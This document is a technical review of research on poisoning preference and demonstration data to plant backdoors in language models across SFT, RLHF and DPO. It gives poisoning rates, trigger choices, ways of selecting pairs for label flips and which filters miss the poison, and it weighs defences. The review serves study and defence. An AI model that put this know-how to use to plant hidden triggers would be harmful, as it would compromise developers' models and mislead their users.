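Rando and Tramèr also trained 7-billion-parameter models with SFT alone on the 5 and 10 percent poisoned datasets, which had been enough for PPO. The trigger did not unlock harmful answers to unseen prompts and topics. They conclude that reinforcement learning made the backdoor universal. On this evidence, reinforcement learning made the attack harder, because it required ten times as much poisoned data as the reward model did, but it also made a successful attack work on a wider range of prompts.

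Two results from poisoned demonstrations limit this conclusion. The SFT backdoors of Souly and colleagues also unlocked harmful answers. Sanderson and colleagues used 90 poisoned demonstrations and measured a success rate above 90 percent on new harmful questions before any preference training.

The most likely explanation is the quality of the poisoned text. Souly's and Sanderson's groups replaced refusals with full compliance. Rando and Tramèr could only promote whichever of two existing replies the crowdworker had judged more harmful, and in many pairs neither reply does what the user asked. Sanderson and colleagues, who used the same Anthropic data, print one pair in which both replies are evasive. Imitating the more harmful of two evasive replies teaches a model little about complying. A reward model can learn from many such pairs which kind of reply to score higher after the trigger,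 and PPO can then push the policy further in that direction than any reply in the data. If this is right, SFT can produce a universal backdoor, but an attacker who can only rank replies doesn't have enough compliant ones to train it.

### How realistic is the attacker?

Rando and Tramèr consider 5 percent possibly impractical for a real attacker. How hard it is to reach depends on how many people do the labeling. Bai and colleagues report that roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80 percent of their data, or 4 percent each on average. To poison 0.5 percent of the data, one of these workers would have to swap about one label in eight. To reach 5 percent, the same worker would have to corrupt everything and still fall short, whereas two workers acting together could get there with about five-eighths of their labels. (These figures assume that the harmlessness data was as concentrated as the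 data overall.)

Anthropic judged these workers mainly by reading their conversations for sophistication and variety, and did not filter them by the accuracy of their labels. A reviewer reading the conversations would probably notice a worker who ended most prompts with the same odd string, but would have no reason to notice one who ranked the replies wrongly. Limiting how much of the data any one person may label would make the 5 percent threshold harder to reach and would have little downside.

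The experiment also assumes, in the attacker's favour, that the developer reuses all the reward model's prompts for PPO, including those with the trigger. Bai and colleagues reused their prompts, but mixed 137,000 of them with 369,000 written by a language model. In that mixture, poisoning 5 percent of the preference prompts would poison about 1.4 percent of the prompts for reinforcement learning. Rando and Tramèr did not test a diluted mixture. If the developer used entirely separate prompts, the trigger might never appear during PPO, so the policy would have little opportunity to learn how the reward model responds to it.

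They also assume that nobody checks the labels. They point out that Bai and colleagues had no such checks, and that curating preference data becomes harder if a developer automatically collects feedback from millions of chat users. Opening many chat accounts is also easier than taking on many contractor jobs. But the developer can give less weight to new accounts or look for accounts whose ratings contradict everyone else's on the same kind of prompt.

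The set-up may have worked against the attacker, because Anthropic's model, rather than the LLaMA models under attack, had written all the replies months or years earlier. An attacker in a live labeling job could try different prompts, keep those that led the target model to produce a clearly harmful reply, and label that reply as preferred. Rando and Tramèr note that the attack might behave differently in a full training run with fresh data. They also call for tests on better data and on models larger than the ones they attacked, which had 7 and 13 billion parameters and are small by today's standards.

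### Finding and removing the backdoor

A developer may suspect a trigger in a model already trained on such data. Rando, Tramèr and colleagues organised a competition on finding such triggers at a 2024 conference on secure machine learning. Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) describe in *Competition Report* how they trained five 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 models with the same method, each with a different trigger and with 25 percent of the data poisoned. Participants received these models and a clean reward model. For each poisoned model, they had to find a short string that made the answers as harmful as possible when added to any question.

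The organisers summed the five models' average rewards, with a lower total meaning more harmful answers. The total was 12.0 without any added string and −37.7 with the planted triggers. The best of the twelve valid entries reached −33.4 and the runner-up −29.7, while five stayed above zero. The runner-up recovered one trigger exactly and missed another by a single punctuation mark. For one model, the winning team found a string that did more damage than the planted trigger but shared no tokens with it, so a search for harmful behaviour can succeed without finding the attacker's own trigger.

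A language model represents each token by a vector of numbers, and frequent use of a trigger in training shifts the vectors of its tokens. All five models started from the same base model, so both leading teams compared the vectors across models and looked for tokens that had moved unusually far in one of them. For four of the models, the winners cut the vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62 candidates. They then replaced tokens at random and kept the changes that lowered the reward.

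A defender will seldom have four sibling models with different triggers to compare. A developer could compare the model with its own earlier checkpoint, but ordinary training also changes the vectors of common words, so the list of candidates would probably be longer. The third-placed team did not use the comparison and reached only −20.4. The poisoning rate was also five times what the attack needs. Rando and colleagues leave open whether the same methods would work at lower rates. A trigger that occurs in fewer training examples should change the vectors less.

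Removing the behaviour may be easier than finding the trigger. In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested a defence on two of the competition models without knowing the triggers. It lowered the attack success rate from over 95 percent to under 1 percent with no loss of helpfulness. The defence relies on their observation that a trigger shifts a model's internal activations in roughly the same direction whatever the prompt. It searches for one such shift that makes the model comply with harmful requests, trains the model to refuse despite the shift, and repeats both steps until performance settles.

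The defender has to supply examples of the unwanted behaviour and of the behaviour that should replace it. This is simple for jailbreaks, because developers know they want refusals. It would be harder for something like the lender recommendation, which nobody would think to test for unless they already suspected it. Zeng and colleagues also worked with the heavily poisoned competition models, so one cannot tell from their figures how well the method copes with a backdoor near the 5 percent threshold.

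### Attempts to repeat the result

The closest thing to a replication is a study by Sanderson and colleagues, which used the same harmlessness data with newer Llama-3 and Qwen3 models. Poisoning the reward model's data alone gave almost no attack success, even at 5 percent, and PPO produced a working backdoor only when the SFT data was poisoned too. Rando and Tramèr had also poisoned their SFT data, for simplicity, but they say in a footnote that the attack still works when that data is clean.

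In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors in Large Language Model Alignment*, Baumann applied the attack to DPO and three related methods that learn directly from preference pairs, and questions how robust they are. Even without a separate reward model, what a model learns to prefer can differ from what it writes. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), two models trained with DPO on data in which 10 percent of the pairs were poisoned learned to prefer the attacker's response in nearly all of the poisoned pairs. On new prompts, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model produced the attacker's behaviour 30 percent of the time and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model only 7 percent. This may be because DPO compares the two responses only with each other, so the preferred one may still be too unlikely for the model to write it.

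## Do other goals and training methods need less poison?

In Rando and Tramèr's attack, the annotator had to poison about 5 percent of the preference pairs to plant a universal backdoor in a model trained with PPO. An attacker might need less poison if the goal is narrower, if they can write the answers, or if the target model is trained with DPO.

Narrow goals have often needed less poison, although the amount varies greatly by target. The evidence that DPO is easier to poison than PPO is weaker. It comes mostly from one study, in which the attacker needed less poison by choosing the preference pairs carefully. Randomly chosen pairs were about as ineffective as they had been with PPO.

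### Praising or criticising a named target

Baumgärtner and colleagues tried to make a model mention a chosen company or group in its answers, with praise in some runs and criticism in others. Like the lender example, the attack has no trigger. The six targets included Coca-Cola, Pfizer and refugees. They used two datasets, the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data, with about 44,000 pairs, and Stanford Human Preferences, with about 349,000 pairs based on votes for answers on Reddit.

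This attacker writes answers as well as labels. Google's PaLM 2 model rewrote good answers so that they mentioned the target in the intended tone. At least half of the poisoned pairs ranked one of these rewritten answers above an ordinary rejected answer. The rest taught the tone by ranking answers that mentioned the target in the wrong tone below another answer.

The reward model learned this easily. Baumgärtner and colleagues measured how often it scored a planted answer above the answer that people had originally preferred, a comparison that never appeared in its training data. With 4.6 percent poison in Anthropic's data, it did so 95 percent of the time for praise and 80 percent for criticism, compared with 31 and 14 percent for a clean reward model. With 1 percent poison in the Reddit data, the figures were 91 and 89 percent, but the clean reward model already scored the planted answers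 higher 62 and 67 percent of the time, so the poison added only 29 and 22 percentage points. Accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at about 72 percent on both datasets, so a standard accuracy test would have missed the attack.

The reward model may have learned to score answers on something other than the target's name. In Anthropic's data the planted answers tended to be longer, and a rule that always picks the longer answer would have chosen them 77 percent of the time. To test this, Baumgärtner and colleagues replaced each target with a similar name, such as a rival company, and left the rest of the answer unchanged. The reward model's preference for the planted answers fell from 88 to 64 percent on Anthropic's data and from 90 to 75 percent on the Reddit data, so the name accounts for part of the effect. An auditor can test a suspect reward model the same way, by swapping or deleting names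 in otherwise identical answers and comparing the scores.

An attacker who wants mentions of any kind needs fewer poisoned pairs. On the Reddit data, 2,000 pairs, or 0.6 percent of the dataset, made the reward model favour the planted answers 98 percent of the time without any pairs that taught tone. However, the model then rated hostile mentions almost as highly as friendly ones.

The policy, an 11-billion-parameter model, went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on data that included the planted answers, then three rounds of Best-of-N training. The table shows six of the 24 combinations of target, tone and dataset. Its last four columns give the percentage of test prompts for which the policy's top-ranked answer mentioned the target in the intended tone.

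| Dataset, target and tone | Reward model prefers planted answer (%) | After SFT | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Pfizer, praise | 94.1 | 11.6 | 72.6 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Anthropic, refugees, praise | 95.4 | 3.1 | 20.2 | 78.6 | 99.7 |
| Anthropic, Planned Parenthood, criticism | 91.9 | 2.4 | 10.9 | 43.2 | 75.2 |
| Anthropic, Pfizer, criticism | 77.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
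| Reddit, refugees, praise | 91.7 | 8.1 | 25.0 | 29.9 | 33.9 |
| Reddit, Coca-Cola, praise | 94.0 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 5.4 | 6.1 |

Each round amplifies the poison because the reward model selects the answers for the next round of fine-tuning. If it gives higher scores to answers that mention Pfizer, the language model trains on more of them, and more of its next 32 samples mention Pfizer. Baumgärtner and colleagues count an attack as successful if the rate rises over the rounds and reaches at least 10 percent, which 18 of the 24 attacks did. Praise reached 99 percent or more for all six targets on Anthropic's data, while criticism ranged from 0.6 to 75 percent there and from 1 to 39 percent on the Reddit data.

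Two conditions helped predict whether attacks succeeded. With one weak exception, attacks failed when the reward model preferred the planted answer less than about 83 percent of the time. They always succeeded when the model already produced the wanted mention in more than 5.3 percent of cases after SFT. But these conditions do not explain every result. Praise for refugees on Anthropic's data and praise for Coca-Cola on the Reddit data started at almost the same rate, with similarly biased reward models, but ended at 99.7 and 6.1 percent respectively.

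### Which stage needed the poison?

In all of these runs, Baumgärtner and colleagues poisoned both the SFT data and the reward model's data. They did not train a policy with only one of them poisoned. To estimate what would happen if the attacker could reach only the SFT data, they had a clean reward model rank the poisoned policies' answers. After SFT and the first round, it seldom chose an answer with the wanted mention, even though the policy had produced some. It did not choose such answers often until most of the samples contained the mention.

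This result is the basis for their advice to keep the SFT data separate from the reward model's data, or to get the latter from a trusted source. The defence may work better than this test suggests, because the later policies mentioned the target so often as a result of being trained with a poisoned reward model. With a clean one, the mentions might never have become common. When only the reward model is poisoned, an estimate based on correlations across the 24 attacks suggests that the attacker would probably succeed only if the clean policy already mentioned the target in more than about 5 percent of its answers, which it would not do for an obscure lender.

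The strongest attacks are also easy to notice, because a few minutes of testing would expose a model that praises Pfizer in reply to almost every question. Counting names in a sample of rollouts after each round would show the rise in mentions early. Baumgärtner and colleagues suggest that an attacker could aim for mentions only on certain prompts, but they did not test this.

### Making answers longer

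A change in answer length is harder to notice in any single conversation. Wang, Wu and colleagues chose it as the attacker's goal in *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* because commercial services usually charge by the token, so longer answers cost more. Their attacker is an annotator who can only flip labels.

RankPoison selects which preference labels to flip. It starts with pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer. It then discards pairs whose answers a clean reward model scores very differently for quality, since flipping those would damage safety and draw attention. Finally, it flips the labels on the remaining pairs with the largest difference in length.

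Wang and colleagues tested RankPoison on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained with PPO. The average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens, and the poisoned model gave a longer answer than the clean one on 73 percent of test prompts. Flipping random labels raised the average to 74 tokens and lengthened answers on 57 percent of prompts. It also made more answers harmful: 13.7 percent, compared with 9.9 percent for RankPoison and 7.4 percent for the clean model. Without the step that protects safety, RankPoison's answers reached 116 tokens, but 16.7 percent were harmful.

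Careful selection thus helped an attack on PPO, whereas Rando and Tramèr found it made little difference. The attacks' different goals may explain this. Any pair of answers with unequal lengths can teach a preference for length, and every model can already write a longer answer. But many pairs in the jailbreak study contained no answer that complied with the request.

Wang and colleagues also tried to limit the effect to one common type of question. The poisoned model gave longer answers than the clean one on 70 percent of those questions. But it also did so on 54 percent of other questions, where the average answer grew from 62 to 71 tokens. An auditor could detect either version of the attack by checking how often each annotator prefers the longer answer. RankPoison picks the pairs with the largest gaps in length, so the labels it flips should stand out.

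BadGPT, an earlier attack from 2023, had an even narrower goal. According to Baumgärtner and colleagues, a trigger word in the prompt led the reward model to give high scores to wrong sentiment labels, and the policy then learned to misclassify texts containing the word. Wang and colleagues object that annotators can usually change only the rankings, and that a search of the dataset would easily find such an unusual word.

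### DPO and the 0.5 percent result

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, adapted Rando and Tramèr's attack to DPO, using the same harmlessness data. They report that the attack worked with 0.5 percent of the data poisoned, or about 212 pairs, compared with at least 4 percent for PPO.

The attacker in this study does not pick pairs at random. The attacker first trains a model with DPO on the clean data and then gives each pair a score. With $h$ and $\beta$ as in the DPO loss, the score is

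$$s = \beta\,(h^+ - h^-)$$

The score measures how strongly the clean model favours the answer that people preferred. The attacker flips the labels on the pairs with the highest scores. A well-trained model's ranking is then furthest from the labels on these pairs, and DPO makes its largest updates on such pairs.

Pathmanathan and colleagues measured success on 200 test prompts in two ways. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5, and a clean reward model scored the answers with and without the trigger. A larger gap between those scores means the trigger did more harm. The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B after five passes over the data.

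| Poisoned share | GPT-4 rating, random pairs | GPT-4 rating, chosen pairs | Reward gap, random pairs | Reward gap, chosen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 | 0.08 | 2.46 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 | 0.36 | 2.95 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 | 3.02 | 5.55 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 | 4.26 | 5.80 |

By GPT-4's rating, poisoning 0.5 percent of the data with selected pairs did as much harm to DPO as poisoning 4 percent with random ones. Random pairs had almost no effect at 1 percent and a clear effect at 4 percent, which is close to the threshold Rando and Tramèr found for PPO with random pairs. The eightfold reduction comes from selecting the pairs, and these figures give little reason to think DPO is more vulnerable than PPO to an attacker who can't select them.

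DPO may be more vulnerable than PPO to an attacker who can choose which pairs to poison, since careful selection did not help Rando and Tramèr against PPO. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that well-chosen pairs have less effect in RLHF because it first learns a reward and then optimises it. They did not run PPO themselves, so the comparison combines two studies with different measures and different amounts of training. In RankPoison, careful selection did help against PPO for at least one goal.

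The amount of training matters a lot. With 0.5 percent poison and two passes over the data, the model trained on chosen pairs had a harmfulness rating of 2.09, close to the 1.99 for random pairs. Rando and Tramèr's 5 percent threshold for PPO comes from a single pass. The results are also noisy, since the rating for random pairs drops by half a point between 4 and 5 percent poison. On another model, Mistral 7B, the reward gap after five passes was only 1.6 at 0.5 percent poison but 4.6 at 1 percent. And an average rating of 3.42 doesn't show how many answers complied with the harmful request.

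Pathmanathan and colleagues also flipped labels without adding a trigger, to make the model more harmful in general. This took far more poison than the attacks with a trigger. Flipping a carefully selected 25 percent of the labels had about the same effect as flipping 50 percent at random.

To choose the pairs, an attacker needs access to the whole dataset and a copy of the target model. The best pairs for one model are often not the best for another. Llama 2 shared almost none of its highest-scoring pairs with the other two models in the study, while Mistral and Gemma shared 22 percent of their top 0.5 percent. An annotator who labels answers as they arrive could not carry out this attack, but someone who edits a public dataset could if the developer is likely to train a known open model on it.

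Several standard filters failed to find the poison. Removing the tenth of the data with the highest loss missed most of it, however the attacker had chosen the pairs. Removing the tenth with the lowest loss caught about 60 percent of the pairs chosen by score, but few of those chosen at random. Relabelling may work better against the pairs chosen by score, because they are the ones where the clean model is most certain which answer is better, and a second annotator will probably find their labels easier to check than most.

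### Writing the answers as well as the labels

An attacker who writes both answers in a pair can show the model exactly what to say, but DPO may still need a lot of this poison. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* tested an attack meant to make a model speak negatively about artificial intelligence whenever the subject comes up, even if the user has not asked for an opinion. Poisoning 10 percent of the pairs raised the attack success rate from 1 percent to only 30 percent for Pythia and 7 percent for Qwen.

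In the same paper, the attack on SFT succeeded at least 99 percent of the time with 100 poisoned examples about artificial intelligence in a set of 10,000. But the model only had to choose one of three sentiment labels, and the experiment used different models, so the gap overstates the difference between the methods.

Differences in training may partly explain why the BenchDoor results disagree with those of Pathmanathan and colleagues. The BenchDoor models trained for one pass over the data, while Pathmanathan and colleagues used up to five. The BenchDoor trigger was also a broad topic instead of a fixed string. Each BenchDoor figure comes from a single run.

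*PoisonBench* gives a better idea of how much such results vary, because it applies the same attack to 22 models. The attacker poisons 3 percent of Anthropic's preference data, or about 4,800 pairs, to make the model mention a chosen term (Tesla, Trump, Starbucks or "immigration") when a trigger is present. GPT-4o-mini adds the term to answers that people had preferred. The SFT data stays clean, and DPO makes one pass over the preference data. The paper measures success as the increase in the share of answers containing the term, compared with a clean model.

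The average success rate across the four names ranged from 0.7 percent for Yi-1.5-9b to 82 percent for Qwen-1.5-14b. Results could differ just as much between names for the same model. Llama-2-7b mentioned Tesla in 4 percent more answers but Trump in 96 percent more. With five passes instead of one, Yi-1.5-9b still mentioned Tesla and Trump in less than 10 percent more answers.

The choice of trigger made a similar difference. Most of the tests used an ordinary short question that could follow almost any request. With this trigger, the Tesla attack on Llama-3-8b succeeded 6 percent of the time. With a string that fitted poorly into the conversation, it succeeded 97 percent of the time, with the same poison fraction and training method. Any single figure for how much poison DPO needs is therefore of limited use. The attacker also faces a trade-off, because strings that look out of place are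 the easiest for a filter to find.

Blocking the exact trigger may not be enough once a model has learned it. *PoisonBench* also tied a backdoor to dates, and this backdoor reduced Llama-3-8b's helpfulness score from about 63 to 27. On later dates that never appeared in training, the score was still 28 to 32. A developer who suspects such a backdoor would have to test a range of dates, including future ones.

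### What happens at very small doses?

The log-linear relation in *PoisonBench* comes from varying the poison fraction $r$ between 0.01 and 5 percent. For Tesla and Llama-3-8b, the fitted line for the name's frequency $f$ is

$$\log f = 143.37\,r - 7.41$$

Each extra percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by about four. This line puts the frequency at about 0.06 percent without poison, 0.12 percent with 0.5 percent poison, and 4.5 percent with 3 percent poison. It therefore implies that small doses have little effect, although the paper concludes that even a tiny amount of poison can change a model substantially. The relation can't hold over the whole range, because the corresponding line for Trump gives a frequency above 100 percent at a poison fraction of 3 percent.

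### Damaging one quality at a time

The second attack in *PoisonBench* flips labels to make triggered answers worse in one respect, such as helpfulness or honesty. It poisons 5 percent of the pairs (about 3,100) in Ultrafeedback, a dataset that rates each answer on several qualities separately. The attacker favours pairs whose answers are about equally good overall but differ in the chosen quality. A reviewer who looks only at overall quality would see little wrong with the flipped labels, so an audit has to check each quality separately.

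Helpfulness, as scored by an open reward model, fell by 21 to 58 points, depending on the model tested. Honesty fell by less than 12 points in every model and hardly changed in some. The same amount of poison can therefore seriously damage one quality and barely affect another.

*PoisonBench* also tested four alternatives to DPO on Llama-2-7b. Averaged over attacks on helpfulness and harmlessness, the damage was 30 points with DPO and between 27 and 29 points with three of the alternatives, including one designed to tolerate wrong labels. The fourth, IPO, reduced the damage to 23 points. It may fit the poisoned pairs less closely because it aims for a fixed gap between the two answers, whereas DPO keeps rewarding a wider one.

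Moving the poison to SFT had a much larger effect. In the attack that inserts names, average success on Phi-2 rose from 3.6 percent with poisoned DPO data to 86.4 percent with poisoned SFT data. Two other models were similarly vulnerable at the SFT stage. This is a fairer comparison than the one in the BenchDoor paper because the goal stayed the same. But Phi-2 was among the models most resistant to the DPO attack. For a model such as Qwen-1.5-14b, where the DPO attack already succeeded 82 percent of the time, the rate could rise by at most 18 points.

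### Poison without false labels

*DPOison-VL* (Jian and Yang, 2026) describes an attack on DPO for models that answer questions about images. The attacker adds preference pairs whose images have been changed too slightly for people to notice. Relabelling would not expose the attack, because the preferred answer in every added pair is correct. The image changes make the training updates resemble those that would teach a wrong answer about a different kind of image. The attacker needs the initial model's weights to calculate these changes.

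One task was to make a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model call a red traffic light green. With 2 percent of the pairs poisoned, the model did so on 98 percent of new, unaltered images. In a second task, also with 2 percent poison, it mistook one politician for another on 80 percent of images. In a third, with 5 percent poison, it mistook red cars for blue ones on 67 percent of images. Random changes of the same size to the images had almost no effect.

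For comparison, Jian and Yang also flipped labels directly, without altering images. At the same poison fractions, this succeeded 98.5 percent of the time for traffic lights, 84 percent for politicians and 64 percent for cars. These rates are far above those in the BenchDoor experiment, which used at least twice as large a share of poison. The difference is probably due to the attacker's goal. Each question here has a short answer, and the attacker's wrong answer is one that the model already gives for other images, so DPO only has to shift probability between them. In the BenchDoor attack, the model had to produce an unprompted opinion that it had almost never expressed before.

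The model makes its errors on ordinary images, without any trigger, so a routine test with enough red traffic lights would reveal them. Jian and Yang report 97 percent clean accuracy for the traffic-light task, but that figure doesn't reflect these errors because it covers only images of green lights.

### How few flipped labels could be enough?

Experiments show what particular attacks achieved, but a better attack might need less poison. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) calculate the smallest number of flipped labels that would lead to a given policy. They assume the attacker knows the whole dataset but can change only the labels.

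Their main result assumes a simple reward model. A fixed language model turns each answer into a list of $n$ numbers, called features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. For pair $i$, let $d_i$ be the difference between the features of the two answers, and let $\theta_i$ be the probability that an annotator prefers the first. If training finds the best possible weights $w$, the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss is zero, which means that

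$$\sum_i \theta_i\, d_i = \sum_i \sigma(w \cdot d_i)\, d_i$$

The labels appear only on the left, in a single sum, so two sets of labels with the same sum produce the same reward model, even if one contains far fewer flips.

Suppose length is the only feature. Flipping one pair whose answers differ by 400 words changes the sum as much as flipping four pairs that differ by 100 words each. This helps explain why RankPoison chooses the pairs with the largest gaps in length. With more features, the attacker has to match one sum for each feature. If the dataset has many more pairs than the model has features, many sets of flips will do this, and a standard optimisation program can find the smallest.

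Kusaka and colleagues start from an existing attack and ask how much cheaper it could be. Let $\Delta$ be the list of changes that the attack makes to the labels, and let $P\Delta$ be the part of those changes that affects the reward model. The number of flips needed is then at least

$$\frac{\lVert P\Delta\rVert_2^2}{\lVert P\Delta\rVert_\infty}$$

The numerator is the sum of the squared entries of $P\Delta$, and the denominator is its largest entry in absolute value. The paper also proves an upper bound that never exceeds the amount of poison used in the original attack. In simulations with random data, the amount of poison needed fell once the number of pairs was at least about five times the number of features.

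On real language models, the number of flips needed fell only modestly. Kusaka and colleagues used RankPoison to select 5 percent of the labels for flipping, applied their method to reduce that number, and trained three models with DPO. They needed 8 to 13 percent fewer flips on a dataset of about 74,000 pairs, and 20 to 30 percent fewer on one of about 161,000 pairs, which lowered the poisoned fraction of the larger dataset to between 3.5 and 4 percent. The attack with fewer flips was sometimes weaker. For the Phi-3.5-mini model on the larger dataset, the average increase in answer length fell from 55 to 27 percent. The method did not reduce the number of flips on a third dataset, which had fewer training pairs than the models had features.

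With more features, an attacker should therefore have to flip more labels, as long as the features stay fixed. In practice, developers usually train the whole reward model, including the features. Kusaka and colleagues show that the minimum number of flips could then be much lower in the worst case, but they consider this case too pessimistic to describe real training. The theory also assumes that the attacker can change labels by fractions and that training finds the exact optimum, whereas real labels have to be rounded and real training stops early.

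The equation also helps explain when the share of poison matters and when the count does. If a developer doubles the dataset with clean pairs of the same kind, both sums double, and the attacker has to flip twice as many labels to get the same reward model. The share therefore matters for an attack without a trigger. But a feature that occurs only with a trigger is zero in every clean pair, so clean pairs add nothing to either side of the equation, however many there are, and the poisoned pairs alone determine the feature's weight. The paper doesn't cover this second case, because its attacker cannot alter prompts, but the case is consistent with the contrast that Pathmanathan and colleagues found between backdoors and plain label flipping.

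In theory, DPO should not need fewer flipped labels than RLHF. With the same preference data and ideal training, both methods reach the same optimal policy, so the same flipped labels should do the same damage. Any real difference must come from how actual training departs from that ideal, such as how long it runs and which answers the policy samples.

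## Does the gap survive a controlled comparison?

Poisoning demonstrations seems to take much less data than poisoning preferences, but the size of the gap depends on how it is measured. Sanderson and colleagues planted a jailbreak backdoor by poisoning 90 demonstrations, which made up 2 percent of their refusal examples and 0.37 percent of all their SFT examples. Rando and Tramèr had to poison 5 percent of the preference pairs, or about 2,130 pairs. That percentage is two and a half times the share of refusal examples and about 14 times the share of all SFT examples, and the number of pairs is nearly 24 times the number of demonstrations.

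None of these ratios shows how much of the gap is due to the kind of data, because the two studies used different base models and measures of success, and tested at different stages of training. The 90 demonstrations gave a success rate above 90 percent immediately after SFT, while Rando and Tramèr's 5 percent is the poisoning rate needed to affect a model that had finished RLHF.

A fairer test would be to poison each stage of one pipeline in turn and examine the finished model each time. The experiments by Sanderson and colleagues come close to this.

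### One pipeline, poisoned at each stage

Sanderson and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They ran SFT on 4,500 refusal examples and 20,000 ordinary instructions, then DPO, PPO, or DPO followed by PPO, all on the Anthropic harmlessness data that Rando and Tramèr had used. The trigger was an ordinary English phrase, and in most runs it was the same at every stage. They poisoned demonstrations by replacing the refusal with a harmful answer, and preference data by adding the trigger to randomly chosen pairs and swapping their labels.

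They then gave each model 250 new harmful requests, with and without the trigger, and inspected the answers to see whether it complied. This measure is lenient, since an answer that only offered to help counted as compliance. They therefore also scored the answers with a clean reward model, which tended to give lower scores to those with more harmful detail.

Poisoned demonstrations alone had almost no effect on the finished models. Clean DPO and clean PPO both brought the success rate close to zero at every model size. On Qwen 1.7B, clean DPO brought it to zero even when 4 percent of the refusal examples (180) were harmful.

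Poisoning the DPO data alone worked well. On Qwen 1.7B, the attack succeeded 92.8 percent of the time with 1.5 percent of the pairs poisoned, and 100 percent of the time with 2 percent. Pathmanathan and colleagues had to poison about 4 percent of pairs, chosen at random, to see a clear effect, but they used different models and a different measure.

Poisoning the reward model's data alone failed, with a success rate near zero even at 5 percent.

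The ranking therefore depends on when the model is tested. Immediately after SFT, 90 poisoned demonstrations had about the same effect as 640 poisoned preference pairs had in DPO. In the finished model, only the preference pairs still had an effect. Guo and colleagues, who compared SFT and RLHF without later training on clean data, also found that poisoning SFT took the least poisoned data and that poisoning RLHF worked worst.

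The comparison between DPO and PPO is less well controlled. DPO updated all of the model's weights, while PPO trained only an adapter, although the researchers raised the learning rate to compensate. PPO also used a larger KL coefficient $\beta$ (0.3, compared with 0.1 for DPO), which may explain some of its resistance. The test requests came from the same dataset as the refusal examples, which makes the test easier for poisoned demonstrations than for poisoned preferences.

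### Poisoning two stages at once

The reward-model attack did work when the SFT data was poisoned too. The success rate rose sharply in every model except Qwen 1.7B when 2 percent of the refusal examples and 5 percent of the pairs were poisoned. On Llama 8B, about 22 poisoned demonstrations were enough for the trigger to clearly lower the answers' scores, provided the reward model was also poisoned.

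The attack failed on Qwen 1.7B even with 10 percent of the pairs poisoned. Sanderson and colleagues take this as evidence that the attack needs a model above a certain size, but they tested only one model below that size, and the same model was fully vulnerable through DPO. They also label their main grid of PPO success rates as results for Qwen 1.7B, which must be a mistake because the grid shows the combined attack working. A separate grid of reward scores for Llama 8B confirms that the attack needed both kinds of poison.

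With DPO, either stage of the attack could contribute to the result. Sanderson and colleagues compare ways of dividing a fixed "budget" of 1.5 percent between SFT and DPO, and conclude that splitting it works better than using it all on one stage. But they add the percentage of 4,500 refusal examples poisoned for SFT to the percentage of about 42,500 preference pairs poisoned for DPO, so equal budgets can contain very different numbers of poisoned examples. The table shows their results for Qwen 1.7B with the budgets converted into approximate numbers of poisoned examples.

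| Poisoned demonstrations | Poisoned pairs | Total items | Sum of the two shares | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 0 | 180 | 4% | 0% |
| 0 | 640 | 640 | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0 | 850 | 850 | 2% | 100% |
| 22 | 425 | 450 | 1.5% | 100% |
| 90 | 210 | 300 | 2.5% | 60.8% |

The case for splitting is stronger when the attacks are compared by number of poisoned items rather than by percentage. The split attack used about 450 items and always succeeded, while the attack on DPO alone used about 640 and did slightly worse. The last row is weaker evidence because it contains a third fewer poisoned items than the successful split, although Sanderson and colleagues describe it as a larger budget that achieved less because of how it was divided. The paper reports no repeat runs, so small differences between rows may be due to chance.

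These combined attacks depend on using the same trigger at both stages. In another test on Llama 8B, the researchers poisoned 1 percent of the refusal examples with one trigger and 1 percent of the DPO pairs with another. The answers scored 1.14 on average without a trigger, 0.44 with the SFT trigger and −5.23 with the DPO trigger. Using both triggers gave about the same result as the DPO trigger alone. In the PPO version, with 3 percent of the pairs poisoned, neither trigger had much effect.

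Two attackers who don't know of each other would therefore gain little, although the paper describes the threat as coming from several adversaries. The main concern is a single attacker with access to both datasets, or two who agree on a trigger. A developer can look for a shared trigger by searching for phrases that are unusually common in both datasets and checking whether the answers or labels change when those phrases appear.

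In the three-stage runs, which used Llama 8B and Qwen 8B, a clean DPO stage after poisoned SFT suppressed most of the backdoor, and PPO with a poisoned reward model did not bring it back. When the DPO data was poisoned, the backdoor survived into PPO, whether or not SFT was poisoned too. These results suggest another defence. A developer with one trusted preference dataset could run DPO on it before using a less trusted reward model.

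The same result casts doubt on the researchers' claim that clean preference training only deactivates the SFT backdoor. In the two-stage runs where the backdoor worked, the preference data was poisoned, so the model never went through clean preference training. In the three-stage runs, clean training came before poisoned training, and the backdoor stayed suppressed. The backdoor may still leave traces that some other kind of training could revive, but these experiments do not show that.

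### Did the 2023 attack need poisoned demonstrations?

Poisoning the reward model alone failed, which seems to contradict Rando and Tramèr. But their main runs also had poisoned SFT data, and they give no figures for their claim that the attack works without it.

Their attack may also have depended on the poisoned demonstrations. They found no universal backdoor after SFT alone, but this doesn't rule out a smaller effect. They generated their PPO models' answers by always choosing the most likely next token. If they tested the SFT models the same way, a model that complied with 3 percent of triggered requests when sampled could have looked safe. PPO learns from sampled answers, so it could have reinforced the few compliant ones.

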